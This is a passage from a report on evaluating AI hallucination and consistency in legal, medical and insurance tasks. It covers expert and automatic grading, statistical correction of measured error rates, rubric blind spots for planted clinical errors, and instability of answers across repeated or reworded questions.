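A result near 40% is impressive for work of this length, but Alexander doesn't say how often the product's work on the other 60% or so was as good as the reference, slightly worse or unusable, which is what a buyer most needs to know. With only 50 tasks, the result also has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

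CoCoBench's graders record the right kinds of error. They separate fabricated authorities from real ones that don't support the claim, and partial support from none. But the announcement gives no rates for these errors and no measure of agreement among the attorneys. It also doesn't state whether the attorneys knew which answer was the product's. Alexander writes that the leaderboard changes once testers evaluate legal AI like legal work, but he gives no competitor's score.

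Thomson Reuters wrote the tasks, supplied the product, organised the grading and chose what to publish. Its engineers also use CoCoBench to improve CoCounsel Legal, so the product may have become better at the test than at other legal work. Testing a competitor's product blind on the same 50 tasks would provide much stronger evidence. Harvey, another seller of legal AI, built its research test from case-law problems that leading models could not solve (Toulme, 2026, *Introducing BigLaw Bench*), so low scores on it partly result from how Harvey chose the problems.

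### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

The most widely used medical tests that experts helped write come from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages and about 48,000 rubric criteria. Doctors wrote the criteria, but a model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, which is reassuring only if doctors agree with each other fairly often.

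A HealthBench score covers more than hallucination. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists accuracy, safety, communication and completeness among the qualities it assesses. A model can lose points for failing to ask about a symptom, even if every statement it makes is true.

Scores depend heavily on which conversations and criteria OpenAI includes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's reasoning version scored 67.2% on the full test, 46.2% on a harder subset and 95.7% on a version limited to criteria that two or more physicians had validated. Models may therefore lose most of their points on criteria that fewer than two physicians validated. Those criteria may test finer points of medicine or just reflect one doctor's preferences.

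*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) covers questions that clinicians ask in their work, with 525 tasks selected from 15,079 candidates. Each task uses a conversation that a physician wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff, about a patient's care, paperwork or medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric. *InclusionMed* (2026), which reuses the test, describes a score from 0 to 100, adjusted for length so that a model gains less by writing more.

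OpenAI also asked physicians to answer every task, each working in their own specialty with web access and no time limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch.

| Who or what answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
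| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Developers have since released newer models, and the result of 59 that Hicks and colleagues reported has fallen to eleventh place in one public index of results.

Hicks and colleagues made tasks that were difficult for OpenAI's recent models about 3.5 times as common as in the candidate pool, and in about a third of the tasks physicians were trying to make the model fail. A score of 59 therefore doesn't mean that 41% of the advice was wrong. For example, if 10% of the candidate tasks were difficult, and a model scored 20 on those and 80 on the rest, it would score 74 on the whole pool but only 59 on a test in which 35% of the tasks were difficult.

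The Becker's Physician Leadership article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* notes that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. This could bias the results in either direction. Choosing tasks that OpenAI's models performed poorly on puts those models at a disadvantage. But the physicians wrote the conversations in OpenAI's own product, so the tasks may resemble those OpenAI designed it to handle.

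The physicians' score of 44 out of 100 is the hardest to interpret, because specialists with unlimited time seem unlikely to give advice that poor. They may have written the way busy doctors write to colleagues, answering the question without listing every precaution, as the lawyers did for Vals AI. The result is good evidence that the models meet more of the rubrics' criteria, but weaker evidence that patients would be better off with the models' answers.

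*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases, uses a stricter scoring rule. Each case has 30 criteria, and an answer that meets fewer than 10 of them gets no credit. This threshold limits how much good answers can make up for useless ones in the average. A professional test could go further and give no credit to any answer with a dangerous error.

### Grading errors by severity

A severity scale grades an error by the harm it could do to the patient. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, applied one to clinical notes that models wrote from consultations. The models were summarizing consultations they had been given, so the error rates don't show how often they would mislead a doctor who asked them for advice.

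Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from notes produced by 18 combinations of models, prompts and workflows, and report a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. An error is major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. Respan, a software vendor that summarises the study, reports that 44% of hallucinations were major, which would be about 84 of 191, against 16.7% of omissions. A fifth of hallucinations were in the plan, the part of the note that sets out what staff should do next.

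All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a medical AI company in London, and the hallucination rate they reported is at the bottom of the published range. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, gives that range as 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in tasks and definitions could explain much of the spread. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries. Only one of those studies analysed the risk to patients.

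Insurers could easily adapt the scale by calling an error major if it could change whether the insurer pays, or how much. In the warehouse example, the invented endorsement and the missing roof inspection would be major errors, and the remark about federal flood insurance would be minor.

Experts may not agree on which errors are major, however. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answers to HealthBench questions and used the same test of severity on them. Two of twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, judged each of 117 errors. In 80.3% of their judgements, they thought the error would change diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 81 of the errors, or 69.2%.

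These figures imply that both reviewers called the error significant in 76 cases, both called it insignificant in 5, and they disagreed in 36. Two people who each said "significant" at random 80.3% of the time would agree 68.4% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.03. Kappa is low partly because most verdicts were "significant", and Farrow and colleagues found that the disagreements were concentrated in four of their 13 types of error. Even so, when one reviewer called an error insignificant, the other usually called it significant.

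Magesh and colleagues' graders agreed far more, with a kappa of 0.77, probably because their question was easier. A grader can look up whether a case supports a statement, but the effect of a wrong blood pressure target on treatment depends on the patient, and Farrow and colleagues' reviewers had no full medical history. An insurer that wants consistent severity grades should give its graders the whole claim file and written rules with examples.

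### Is expert judgement the gold standard?

Farrow and colleagues call clinical review the "gold standard" for judging medical answers. The legal evidence supports relying on experts at least for checking answers against judgments. A grader had to be able to read a judgment to see that Westlaw's tool had reversed *Robers* and presented a company's promise as a court's ruling.

The case is weaker when the standard is an answer an expert wrote in advance. Attorneys preferred CoCounsel Legal's work to the expert reference on nearly 40% of tasks. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a large set of medical tests, mentions that some new models can correct poor reference answers. A grader who strictly followed a faulty reference would mark those corrections as errors. Vals AI let its graders depart from the reference when they thought it was wrong or incomplete, which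 is sensible but makes the result depend more on who is grading. In one case, ChatGPT told the user to look up campaign contribution limits on an official website instead of answering. The graders still gave it an average of half a point, and Vals AI couldn't explain why.

High agreement doesn't prove that the graders are right. Kappa measures how consistently people apply a standard, so graders can have a high kappa even when the standard is poor. Under Magesh and colleagues' rules, a legal citation was incorrect if its year was off by one. Any two careful people would agree on that, but the rule puts a wrong year in the same category as a reversed judgment.

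Most of these studies are also small. With 202 questions, the 17% rate for Lexis+ AI has a margin of error of about 5 points, and Westlaw's 33% has one of about 6.5. The full sample is large enough to tell the two products apart, but the 22 questions with false premises are too few to compare them on. Vals AI's finding that most participants struggle with questions about several jurisdictions is based on 14 questions.

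Samples are small because expert grading is expensive. Vals AI needed two grades for each of five answers to 199 questions, or 1,990 grades in all. If each grade took ten minutes and graders charged $300 an hour, the grading would cost about $100,000. Checking every citation takes much longer. The students who helped Fan and colleagues spent about an hour per answer, and at that pace the 1,990 grades would cost about $600,000.

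Tired graders probably miss more errors, especially in long answers with many citations. If so, a study will overstate the accuracy of products that write the longest answers. Organisers can test for this by shuffling the answers and including some that the grader has already marked. Neither Magesh and colleagues nor Vals AI describes such a check.

The product may change before experts finish grading its answers. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during their test, and the journal published their results about a year after they had collected the answers. Keeping the questions private and grading a new sample after each major update would help, though the insurer or law firm would have to pay the experts each time.

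Answers are hardest to grade when the profession itself disagrees. US federal appeals courts often interpret the same law differently, so Magesh and colleagues named the court in the question. In response to one question, Lexis+ AI said that the Eleventh Circuit had not settled how an employee must prove retaliation for taking family leave. The graders called this a hallucination because the most recent controlling decision had applied a particular standard. They could resolve the question because courts have a known order of authority.

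Medicine has no such hierarchy that applies everywhere. *ClinConsensus* follows Chinese clinical practice and notes that HealthBench, OpenAI's test, does not specifically cover Chinese guidelines. Doctors in Shanghai and Chicago might grade the same answer differently even if both follow the rules of their own health systems.

The undefined word "storm" in the warehouse policy causes the same problem. If one expert writes the reference answer, the test treats that expert's reading as correct, and a model that gives the other reading appears to hallucinate. A better method is to have ten coverage lawyers answer separately before anyone grades the model. If they split six to four, graders should look for an answer that explains both readings.

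## How far automatic graders agree with experts

Having ten coverage lawyers grade the answers to every question is too expensive for most benchmarks, so most large ones use an automatic grader. Automatic graders also make mistakes, which can push a published rate well above or below the true one. Researchers can estimate this error, and sometimes remove it, by having experts grade a sample of the same answers.

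### Sensitivity and specificity

Comparing a grader with experts gives its sensitivity, the share of hallucinated answers it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound answers it passes. A single agreement figure, such as the 88% that HalluHard's grader reached on content, combines the two and can't be used to correct a measured hallucination rate for the grader's errors. The experts also have to mark some answers that the grader passed, because checking only its flags by hand, as Masimov and colleagues did, can't reveal the errors it missed.

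The measured rate depends on both figures:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers about insurance policies contain a hallucination, a true rate of 5%. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.92 flags about 42 of those 50, plus 76 (8%) of the 950 sound answers. The measured rate is about 12%, more than double the true one, and nearly two in three flags are false alarms.

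| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 11.9% |
| 10% | 15.7% |
| 20% | 23.4% |
| 35% | 35.0% |
| 60% | 54.2% |

This grader overstates rates below about 35% and understates higher ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that imperfect graders generally switch from overstating to understating at some rate, which depends on their two error rates. The grader also makes improvements look smaller. If a developer halved a model's true rate from 10% to 5%, the measured rate would fall by only a quarter.

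### Correcting the measured rate

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models. Solving the formula above for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.1185 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.0385 / 0.77 = 5%, the true rate.

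In practice, nobody knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Lee and colleagues give a variance for the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty. With r for the corrected rate, p for the observed rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the grader marks, and the experts' sample contains m₀ sound answers and m₁ hallucinated ones.

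Suppose the grader marks 1,000 answers and experts mark another 200, finding 190 sound and 10 hallucinated. The corrected rate is then 5%, with a margin of about 5.6 points either way. Having the grader mark a million answers would only reduce the margin to about 5 points, because the uncertainty about the grader's specificity would remain. The experts' 200 marks alone would give a margin of about 3 points. When errors are rare, the corrected rate can therefore be less precise than an estimate from a small expert sample alone.

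A newer method, PPI++, avoids this by starting from the experts' own rate and adjusting it by part of the difference between the grader's rate on the full test and its rate on the experts' sample. In this example it would cut the margin only from 3.0 points to about 2.7, even with 1,000 automatic verdicts. Lee and colleagues suggest instead marking a pilot sample, then choosing further answers of whichever kind would reduce the uncertainty most. Here those would be sound answers, because uncertainty about false alarms matters far more than uncertainty about missed errors.

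### When the correction is unreliable

If the measured rate is lower than the grader's false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative. In the insurance example, a measured 6% would become −2.6%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used the correction with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and set the result to zero whenever the measured rate was below 3.2%. That threshold is the grader's false-alarm rate, estimated from three false alarms in 94 cases, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

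The correction is less reliable for weak graders because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and a small denominator magnifies every error in the inputs. Statisticians call this denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader no better than chance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting it. J is 0.77 in the insurance example, but only about 0.32 and 0.40 for the two graders in Google DeepMind's current FACTS test, based on the 320 responses that people also marked. At 0.32, the correction roughly triples any error in the measured rate.

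Using grader error rates measured on one model to correct another model's score is even riskier, because the result can look precise and be wrong. Suppose experts check the grader on model A, which has a true hallucination rate of 5%. Model B's true rate is 4%, but its writing style lowers the grader's specificity from 0.92 to 0.88. The measured rate for B is 14.9%, and correcting it with A's figures gives 9%, almost twice A's true rate, although B hallucinates less.

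Fiedler found a real case in which a comparison that shared one calibration between two models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from a standard test, and Mistral Large graded them. The grader's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. On mathematics questions the two values were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52, and the corrected estimates were more reliable. An insurer comparing two products should therefore have experts mark a sample of answers from each, which removes much of the saving expected from shared calibration.

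### Planted errors and natural ones

If 5% of answers are hallucinated, experts would have to check about 2,000 answers to find 100 hallucinated ones. Many researchers instead plant errors, so they know in advance which answers are false.

For *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) assembled 10,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a false one that a model wrote to resemble it. Three other models saw both answers without the source text and chose which was more accurate. The researchers kept a false answer if at least one model chose it, and classed it as hard if all three did. If no model chose a false answer after repeated attempts to write one, the researchers kept the one closest to the correct answer and classed it as easy.

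They then tested how well models could detect false answers. The F1 scores below range from 0 to 1 and combine sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged answers that are false.

| Model | Without source text | With source text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all answers | 0.737 | 0.877 |
| GPT-4o, hard answers | 0.625 | 0.811 |
| Other general models, average | 0.533 | 0.784 |
| Models adapted for medicine, average | 0.522 | 0.660 |

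These models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current graders, though newer graders may still benefit from seeing the source text. If half the answers shown were false, GPT-4o's results imply a sensitivity of about 0.75 and a specificity of about 0.71 without the text, and about 0.87 and 0.88 with it. Under the same assumption, a program that flagged every answer would score 0.67, which is higher than GPT-4o's score on hard answers without the text.

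When GPT-4o graded answers without the source text, allowing it to reply "not sure" raised its score to 0.795, but it then gave a verdict on only 34% of answers. Omissions were the hardest errors to spot. One small model caught 54% of the answers that left out essential information and 77% of those with invented methods or evidence.

Planted errors may be harder or easier to catch than natural ones. Pandit and colleagues chose errors that fooled models, which makes detection harder. But Farrow and colleagues reused 1,000 of the questions and found that about half the correct answers referred to results from the underlying study, while the false answers rarely did. This accidental clue could make detection easier.

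The mix of planted errors is also artificial. In MedHallu, 76% of the false answers misinterpret the question and 0.5% invent evidence. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) collected natural errors by having BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, answer 962 questions about hospital discharge notes. It got 348 wrong. GPT-4o labelled 98% of the wrong answers as containing factual errors, 82% as incompletely reasoned and 5% as citing fabricated sources, so most had more than one fault. The model's accuracy fell from 74% with one note to 39% with three. A planted error in an otherwise sound answer doesn't reproduce this difficulty with combining documents, so a grader's sensitivity to planted errors may not hold for natural ones.

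Natural errors are also harder for people to label. Three medical students checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts on BioMistral's answers, and their agreement was weak (a kappa of 0.29). Liao and colleagues took the majority vote as the truth, and the students matched it on 89, 87 and 80 answers, so all three agreed on only 56. The correction formula treats expert labels as true, so it can't correct a grader's score when the labels themselves are this uncertain.

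### Dangerous errors that leave a rubric score unchanged

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow and colleagues tested whether rubric scores fall when someone plants a medical error in an answer. They used questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, a test built from online medical cases.

OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two models identified which of 13 error types could fit each answer, and another model planted a single error while changing as little else as possible. In an answer about a child's ear infection, for example, it replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin, which puts children at risk of Reye's syndrome. Software checked the size of the edit, and another model checked that the error could affect the patient's care. Each benchmark's usual grader then scored the original and altered answers separately.

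| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The score did not fall in 69%, 84% and 93% of cases respectively. Some planted errors were arguably minor, since the clinical reviewers thought about a fifth of those they saw would not change the patient's care. But minor errors can't explain the whole result. The reviewers agreed that every wrong dose and every wrong numerical threshold in their sample would change care, yet HealthBench scores fell for only 20% of the wrong doses and 16% of the wrong thresholds.

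The main cause was that the rubrics didn't cover the facts that had changed. For 66% of the altered HealthBench answers, no question-specific criterion covered the planted error. A doctor writing a rubric can predict that an answer about chest pain should mention emergency care, so scores fell for 73% of the errors that involved telling patients to wait when they needed help. But nobody can list every wrong number or invented study in advance, so criteria covered the error in only 12% of answers with a wrong threshold and 5% of those with fabricated evidence.

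Longer rubrics produced fewer ties but didn't solve this, because many of the extra criteria had nothing to do with the error and could favour either version. Better graders helped somewhat. On one set of 2,039 pairs, the score fell in 31% of cases with GPT-4.1 as the grader, 40% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% with GLM 5.2. A majority vote of the three gave 34%, because voting can correct individual graders' mistakes but can't add a criterion missing from the rubric.

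Scores fell more often when the original answer came from a weaker model, partly because its answers were shorter, so the exact percentages depend on the answers tested. But the results are strong evidence that a high rubric score does not show that an answer is free of dangerous errors.

### Two partial remedies

Farrow and colleagues added criteria that named the 13 types of error. With these criteria, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the fabricated evidence and 62% of the treatment errors, but only 31% of the wrong doses, 17% of the wrong thresholds and 2% of the omissions.

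Even the 91% overstates the grader's reliability. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader still called 29 of them fabricated, sometimes because it treated 2026 as a future date. It also rejected eight of ten real studies from before 2024. The grader seems to have rejected almost any study it didn't recognise.

Their other remedy was to search the web for each claim, using a simplified version of SAFE, which they tried on 380 pairs that had tied on the rubric. The program picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the altered answers and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. It also flagged the original text in 55.3% of cases. If the originals were all correct, J would be only about 0.22. But nobody had verified the originals, so some may have been wrong, and the program's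 real performance could be better.

The researchers propose combining rubrics with factual checks and keeping clinical review for high-stakes uses. That seems right, but the factual checks need a reliable collection of sources. The researchers considered MedScore, which searches a medical collection, but it split each answer into about 170 claims, and checking them all would have exceeded their budget. Factual checks are easier for an insurer because the policy and its endorsements are a small, known set of documents.

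### Legal work that has to pass every criterion

The legal AI company Harvey uses a much stricter scoring rule in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law, with more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. In each task, an AI agent receives a short instruction, like one from a partner to a junior lawyer, and a folder of relevant and irrelevant documents.

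In one task, a company is buying a fictional software firm for $458 million. The agent must find the contract terms that a change of owner would trigger, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the documents, and the agent gets credit only if its memo meets all 57. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the deal's economics.

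That reasoning also applies to insurance, where one overlooked condition can decide a claim. But requiring a memo to pass every criterion also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, a perfect memo would have only a 56% chance of passing all 57. LawNext adds the caveat that a company selling legal AI chose the tasks and defined good legal work, though that doesn't make the benchmark unreliable.

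Artificial Analysis runs its own version on 120 private tasks. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first at the July 2026 launch, completing 14.2% of the tasks, although it met 93.6% of the individual criteria. Thirteen of the 28 models completed no tasks. The only grader was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis had checked against a panel of leading models. Agreement with other models is weaker evidence than agreement with lawyers, because the models may make the same mistakes.

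The current version, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, also checks each piece of work for hallucinations against the task's documents. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every criterion, but minor ones don't affect the score. Three graders, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, now mark each criterion, and the score averages the share of graders that pass the whole task.

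| Model, at its highest setting | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

The top score rose from 14.2% to 20.8% between versions, while the leading Claude model's score fell from 14.2% to 7.2%. Neither change shows that models improved or got worse, because the tasks, criteria and graders changed along with the hallucination rule. The table lists 0.03 material hallucinations per task for Astra for Law, the leader, or about four in 120 tasks, so the new rule can have lowered its score by at most about three points.

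Hallucinations may have lowered Muse Spark 1.3's rank considerably. It met the largest share of criteria among the 15 highest-ranked entries but came tenth, with about 200 material hallucinations across the tasks. Graded on the rubric alone, it would have looked like one of the best. The new check compares the work only with the documents supplied, so it might miss an agent's misdescription of a court decision that wasn't among them.

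### The case for and against automatic graders

Cost is the strongest argument for automatic grading. Farrow and colleagues spent $723 on grading, or about five cents for each of the 13,850 altered answers they produced. Experts would have cost nearly $700,000 at the roughly $50 per answer assumed earlier for Vals AI's graders. Most of the evidence about rare errors and small differences between models would not exist without automatic graders.

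Automatic graders can also be fairly consistent. When Farrow and colleagues reran GPT-4.1 on 1,921 HealthBench pairs, 87% had the same outcome and the overall result barely changed. The medical students in Liao and colleagues' study were much less consistent with one another, though they had a harder task. But a grader can also repeat a mistake consistently, and different graders may share it. For example, three models from three developers all misjudged every hard answer in MedHallu.

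Graders may also favour models from their own developers. This was a concern in the FACTS test, though Artificial Analysis reports little of it in its legal test. Graders that lack professional sources can't check some claims, such as whether an insurance policy contains the endorsement an answer cites. This is probably the easiest weakness to fix, as the improvement in MedHallu scores suggests.

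Even a grader that measures rates poorly can be useful for choosing which answers to review. In the example of 1,000 insurance answers, staff would review the 118 or so that the grader flagged. About seven or eight hallucinated answers would remain among the 880 it passed, which cuts the rate from 5% to 0.9%. This result depends on the grader's sensitivity to the errors that occur in the insurer's own work. If the sensitivity were 0.4 instead of 0.85, 30 of the 50 hallucinated answers would reach customers.

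## Repeating and rewording questions to measure drift in interpretation

Graders mark one answer at a time, so even a perfect grader could miss that a model interprets "storm" in the warehouse policy differently from one day to the next. To detect drift, researchers need at least two answers to the same question, and what they can learn from comparing the answers depends on what they change between them.

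| Experiment | What changes | What a different conclusion points to |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Nothing | Chance in how the model produces text |
| Reword it, keeping the meaning | The wording | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Ask it later in a conversation | The text before it | Influence from earlier questions and answers |
| Put it to a later version | The model, or how its provider runs it | A change the customer may not control |

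Repeating a question unchanged provides the baseline for measuring the effects of changes in wording, conversation or version. Suppose a model answers that the policy covers the loss in 70% of runs and that it doesn't in 30%. Two runs with identical wording will disagree 42% of the time, so a researcher who rewords the question once and gets a different answer learns very little about the effect of the wording. Each wording, conversation and version needs many runs.

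A model can interpret a clause the same way every time and still be wrong. A model that always answered that clause 3 covers all water damage would pass all four tests, and taking the majority answer from ten attempts wouldn't correct the mistake. A good test therefore includes edits that ought to change the answer. If a model refused a claim for lack of an inspection, and the handler then adds that a roofer inspected the roof last spring, the model should no longer refuse it for that reason.

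### Counting changed conclusions

The simplest measure is the share of runs that reach the most common conclusion. If 14 of 20 runs find the loss covered and 6 do not, stability is 70%. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of runs that gave each answer, and the sum covers every answer that occurred. For the 14–6 split, this is −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7) − (0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88.

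| Answers in 20 runs | Most common answer | Chance that two runs disagree | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 covered | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 19 covered, 1 not | 95% | 9.5% | 0.29 |
| 14 covered, 6 not | 70% | 42% | 0.88 |
| 10 covered, 10 not | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10 covered, 5 not, 5 unclear | 50% | 62.5% | 1.50 |

Entropy separates the last two rows, which have the same stability. But it does not show which answer is more common, so it would stay the same if a rewording changed the split from 14–6 in favour of cover to 14–6 against. Both measures also depend on the number of runs. If a model gives a different answer in 1% of runs, a test of 20 runs will miss it 82% of the time.

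### Why similar texts can lead to different payments

Counting conclusions requires extracting one from every answer, so comparing the texts directly takes less work. A program converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar uses get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists drawn as arrows. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

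A reinsurance contract shows the weakness of this method. Suppose a reinsurer pays an insurer's storm losses above $20 million per event, and a clause sets how many hours of damage count as one event. A storm causes $15 million of damage in its first three days and another $15 million in the next three. If the clause allows 168 hours, this is one event of $30 million and the reinsurer pays $10 million. If it allows 72 hours, there are two events of $15 million and the reinsurer pays nothing. Here are three possible answers about the clause:

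- A: The reinsurer treats all losses within 72 hours as one event.
- B: The reinsurer treats all losses within 168 hours as one event.
- C: Damage over three consecutive days counts as a single occurrence.

The simplest embedding counts words. A and B have 10 of their 11 words in common, so the cosine is 10/11 and the distance is 0.09. A and C share only the word "as", so the cosine is 1/√(11 × 10) and the distance is 0.90. This measure therefore places A much closer to B, which differs from it by $10 million, than to C, which agrees with it. Modern embeddings would bring A and C closer, because "event" and "occurrence" appear in similar contexts. A and B would probably stay close too, since general similarity doesn't account for how much money depends on one number.

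A coding experiment found a similar mismatch between models' explanations and the behaviour of their code. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models 50 programming problems, edited the problems step by step, and ran the resulting code against the original tests. They also embedded each model's written reasoning and measured its distance from the reasoning for the unedited problem. Readers would usually notice a difference between explanations at a distance of 0.30 or more, yet over half of the explanations that had moved that far came with code that still passed the original tests.

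Code that passed those tests wasn't necessarily right, because some edits changed the task. The task in one problem was to count the segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "characters". After the researchers replaced "characters" with "phonemes", which are units of sound, all six models still split the text at the spaces. When the researchers swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", only 54% of the programs stopped passing the old tests. A model that overlooks such a swap in code might also overlook a change from 72 to 168 hours in a contract, though the researchers didn't test that.

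Embedding results also depend on technical settings. In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) propose using language models to estimate what the parties to a contract meant. One example is the litigation after Hurricane Katrina over whether "flood" in a property insurance policy included water from levees that failed through negligence. They used ten embedding models to measure the distance between the policy's flood clause and various causes of flooding. Natural and man-made causes were mixed in the results, and Arbel and Hoffman took this as support for the court's view that a flood can have a human cause.

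The law professors Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (*Generative Misinterpretation*, *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, January 2026) repeated the measurement with the same models and terms, changing only the reference point for the angles and the method of rescaling the scores. Four reasonable combinations gave four different results: the original finding, an inconclusive result, one that failed a check using unrelated terms, and one that separated natural causes from man-made ones. Arbel and Hoffman (2023) had called such results "fragile" in an earlier draft, which is why they averaged ten models. Averaging reduces the influence of any single model, but it can't correct for a setting that all ten share.

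An insurer that sees a drift score, such as those in the reinsurance framework mentioned earlier, should therefore ask whether it counts changes in conclusions or in wording, because changed conclusions matter much more to a claims desk.

### One legal question, 20 times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, repeated questions without rewording them. They chose 500 US federal appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the names so that a model would be less likely to recall the real outcome. They then asked each of three models 20 times which party should win each case.

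Blair-Stanek and Van Durme set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how readily a model picks a less likely next word, and at 0 it should always pick the likeliest, so all 20 answers should have matched, but often they didn't. They suggest that providers spread requests across different machines, which may round or add numbers in a slightly different order. A tiny difference could change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and that word would then affect the rest of the answer.

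| Model | Questions on which both parties won at least once | Agreement with the real court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude 3.5 was by far the most consistent model but was only slightly better than chance at predicting the court's decision. Low agreement with the court is understandable because the judges had split, but the result shows that consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. The models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, much more often than they agreed with the courts, perhaps because the summaries biased them all in the same direction.

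A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model's weighting of the arguments had changed between runs. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, about twice the number expected by chance, so instability in one model only weakly predicts instability in another.

These rates don't apply directly to a claims desk. The models date from 2024, the questions were unusually hard, and a question counted as unstable if even one of 20 runs gave a different answer. But disputed coverage questions are also hard, and handlers are most likely to want help with them.

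Lowering the temperature doesn't reliably make answers more accurate, although it is often recommended for making them consistent. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that setting the temperature to 0 can increase invented answers for most models. This effect was usually modest compared with that of the choice of model.

### New wording, new verdict

Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about 138 insurance scenarios, with each question worded nine ways, including "yes or no", "no or yes", a negated question and two multiple-choice versions. In one scenario, a car policy covers "accessories", and a minor accident damages a GPS unit inside the car. The researchers read each verdict from the probabilities the model gave to its possible first words, which largely removes the randomness of picking a word. The models were mostly small or old, and many had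 received little training beyond pretraining.

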